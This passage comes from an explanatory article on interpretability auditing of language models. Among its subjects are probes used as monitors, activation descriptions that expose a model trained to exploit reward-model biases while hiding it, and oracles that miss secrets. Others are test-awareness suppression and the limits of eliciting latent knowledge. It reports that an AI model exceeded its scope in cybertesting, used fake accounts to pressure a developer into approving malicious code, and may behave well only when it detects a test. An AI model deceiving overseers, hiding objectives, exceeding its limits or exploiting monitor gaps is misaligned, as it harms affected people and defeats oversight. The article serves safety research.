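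An auditor also needs to explain the standard deviation of 1.5. If the control pairs have a standard deviation of only 0.5, swapping one real citation for another can't account for most of the spread. Fabrication would then contribute a standard deviation of about 1.4, assuming its effect is independent of the other changes. It would raise some scores and lower others by more than a point, and a policy could learn to fabricate citations only in the answers where that raises the score.

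### Monitoring and explanation

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the probe. A probe used as a monitor raises an alarm when a problem is likely, so it only needs to correlate reliably with the problem on the texts it will be run on, even if the model doesn't use the signal. For instance, a harmfulness probe can flag some jailbreaks even when the model complies.

To explain why a model produced an output, an auditor needs evidence that the model used the concept. The harmfulness probe doesn't provide this evidence, so it can't explain why the model complied. In the medical example, "the answer scored low because its citation is fabricated" implies that the same answer with a real citation would have scored higher, which the auditor can check by scoring that version. A developer who wants to change behaviour by editing a concept also needs evidence of use, because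 editing an unused concept won't change the behaviour.

For a monitor, the auditor can skip the reward gap and the erasure, but the tests on new distributions and the false-alarm rate become more important. Suppose a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 scores a million answers, of which 1,000 contain the problem. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold that flags 1 percent of the answers without the problem catches 83 percent of the answers with it. That gives about 830 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 13 is correct.

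The auditor should also compare the monitor with simpler checks on the text. Looking up each reference in a library catalogue may detect fabricated citations better than any probe. Probes are most useful for problems that leave no clear trace in the output.

### Descriptions of hidden states in words

A probe tests for one concept that the auditor chose in advance. Some newer tools instead describe a hidden state in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model for this. The first copy receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, and the finished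 systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

This objective doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many descriptions contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. The claims that matter most to an auditor are about what the model is computing, and it is usually unknown whether those are correct.

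A description, like a probe result, is evidence that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, turn both versions back into vectors, and add the difference to the running model. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the difference at that token, which made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer.

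The method also helped with a test case from Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective exercise, in which Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

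Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With text descriptions, the agent could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions across the response, and found the habit labelled as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The descriptions helped the agent find the common cause of the habits, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

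Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases and not reward models. An auditor who read only the later layer would have missed the central concept.

The grader counted an audit as successful if it showed that the model knew about the biases. This doesn't establish that the knowledge causes the behaviour, since the second stage of training could have taught the model 47 separate habits. If the model also acts on the five biases left out of that stage, and a copy that never read the documents does not, then the model must be applying what it read.

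### A reader that misses what a probe finds

A tool that describes hidden states is itself a trained network, so it can also contain information that it doesn't report. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, demonstrate this with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Then they trained one oracle on hidden states from the original Qwen3-8B and others on hidden states from the copies.

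The table shows that oracles read other models better than the one they trained on, the opposite of what one would expect. It gives the percentage of cases in which an oracle named the secret word, or something close to it, for copies trained only on the clue-giving task.

| Source of the oracle's training data | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Copy with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
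| Copy with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

The failure is specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

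A linear probe on a late layer of the failing oracles still identified the secret word with accuracy well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, although the oracles' own output layers often ranked the word poorly. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracle's training a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the secret word. This is stronger evidence than the probe because it shows that the information reached the oracle in a form its layers could use once their oracle training was undone.

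The probes on the secret-keeping models themselves deserve more caution. They were almost perfectly accurate, even on unrelated prompts, but the training and test data both included hidden states from the same trained copies. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising which copy a hidden state came from, without detecting the secret word itself.

The oracle may miss the secret for the same reason that a reward head ignores a concept. The secret was present throughout the oracle's training data, but if it never helped answer a training question, the oracle wasn't trained to report it. Training on the audited model doesn't always cause this problem, since the description tool in the hidden-objective test started as a copy of the audited model and still named its biases. The experiments also cover only one base model and five words. Still, an auditor shouldn't conclude that a concept is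 absent because an oracle doesn't report it, and should check for the concept with a probe or an oracle trained on a different model.

### Concepts that matter only in some contexts

A model may not use a concept on any input in an audit but still use it on other inputs. Suppose a reward model subtracts a point for a fabricated citation only when the user asks for sources. On other prompts, the reward gap is zero and even perfectly erasing the concept changes nothing. An audit that covers only those other prompts would correctly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept on them, but the conclusion would be wrong for prompts where the user asks for sources.

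Drawing the audit prompts at random from real traffic limits the problem. If none of 400 random pairs shows a response, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.75 percent of such pairs would. Even so, a million answers could include up to about 7,500 exceptions, and the bound may not hold if the traffic changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

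Tools that average over contexts can also miss conditional use. The J-lens reads concepts from a middle layer by using derivatives, which measure how small changes there would affect later computation, and averaging them over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, computes an average for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It recovers more of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it is still one linear map per layer, so it can't represent a concept whose effect reverses between contexts.

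A model's recognition that it is being tested is the most important example of conditional use. A model might behave well because it detects a test, and behave worse in deployment. Ordinary evaluations can't reveal this, because every input in them is a test.

This problem gained practical importance in 2026, after the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while internet access was on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic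 and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or awareness of the test.

A probe that detects test awareness in the newer models wouldn't settle the dispute, because the models could recognise a test and still behave as they would if they hadn't. Suppressing the concept and measuring the behaviour tests this more directly. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe such experiments. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on interpretability research, cites the 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case.

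In 2026, Anthropic took the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and its hidden states on a matched prompt. It then subtracted this direction at every layer while the model took nine alignment evaluations. In three of them, stronger suppression steadily reduced signs that the model was aware of being tested, both in what it wrote and in the text descriptions of its hidden states. In the other six, there were almost no such signs to reduce.

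These measurements confirm that the edit changes awareness. An auditor can conclude that good behaviour depends on awareness only if misbehaviour also increases in the same runs, and by more than it does with random directions of the same size. If suppression leaves behaviour unchanged in an evaluation where the model showed no awareness before the edit, the result is little evidence about evaluations where the model does show awareness.

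A model's writing is a poor guide to whether it is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 percent, and the two flagged conversations were both about designing evaluations.

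The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it registered less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare conditions. Across 11 evaluations, rewriting prompts to be more realistic reduced measured awareness in several and increased it in none.

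### How reliable current monitoring is

AI developers increasingly need monitors that read hidden states. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

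Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn hidden states into text, but Lindsey's December 2026 update says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Outside reviewers were similarly cautious about Anthropic's safety evidence as a whole. In its August 2026 report, the company had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

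Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

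### Can training make a model say what it knows?

If a model reliably reported what it knew, auditors would have less need for probes. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable model to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

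They represent the environment as a graph of variables and their causes, including the model's answer and the reward for it. In their example, a model reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. Developers have to judge answers about sunshine from other evidence.

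Suppose developers judge whether it is sunny from the temperature, and every warm day in the training data happens to be sunny. One model learns to report its best guess about the sun, and another learns to report what the developers would conclude. Both give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same rewards. If the thermometer later jams at 30 degrees during a week of rain, the first model reports that it is cloudy and the second reports that it is sunny.

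The theorem's main assumption is that training doesn't favour any "robustly capable" model over another, where a robustly capable model earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in the environment. Such training may produce the model that simulates the developers' judgement, because the feedback doesn't penalise it. Real training methods may not fit this assumption, since they tend to find some solutions more easily than others. This could favour either honesty or simulation. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest model.

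It also covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use hidden states. But training a probe on human labels creates a similar ambiguity. If the labellers make no mistakes in the training data, "this citation is fabricated" and "a checker would call this citation fabricated" have identical labels, and the probe could learn either. To tell them apart, the auditor needs cases where the truth is known but an ordinary check gives the wrong answer, such as a real paper from an old journal that is missing from the catalogue.
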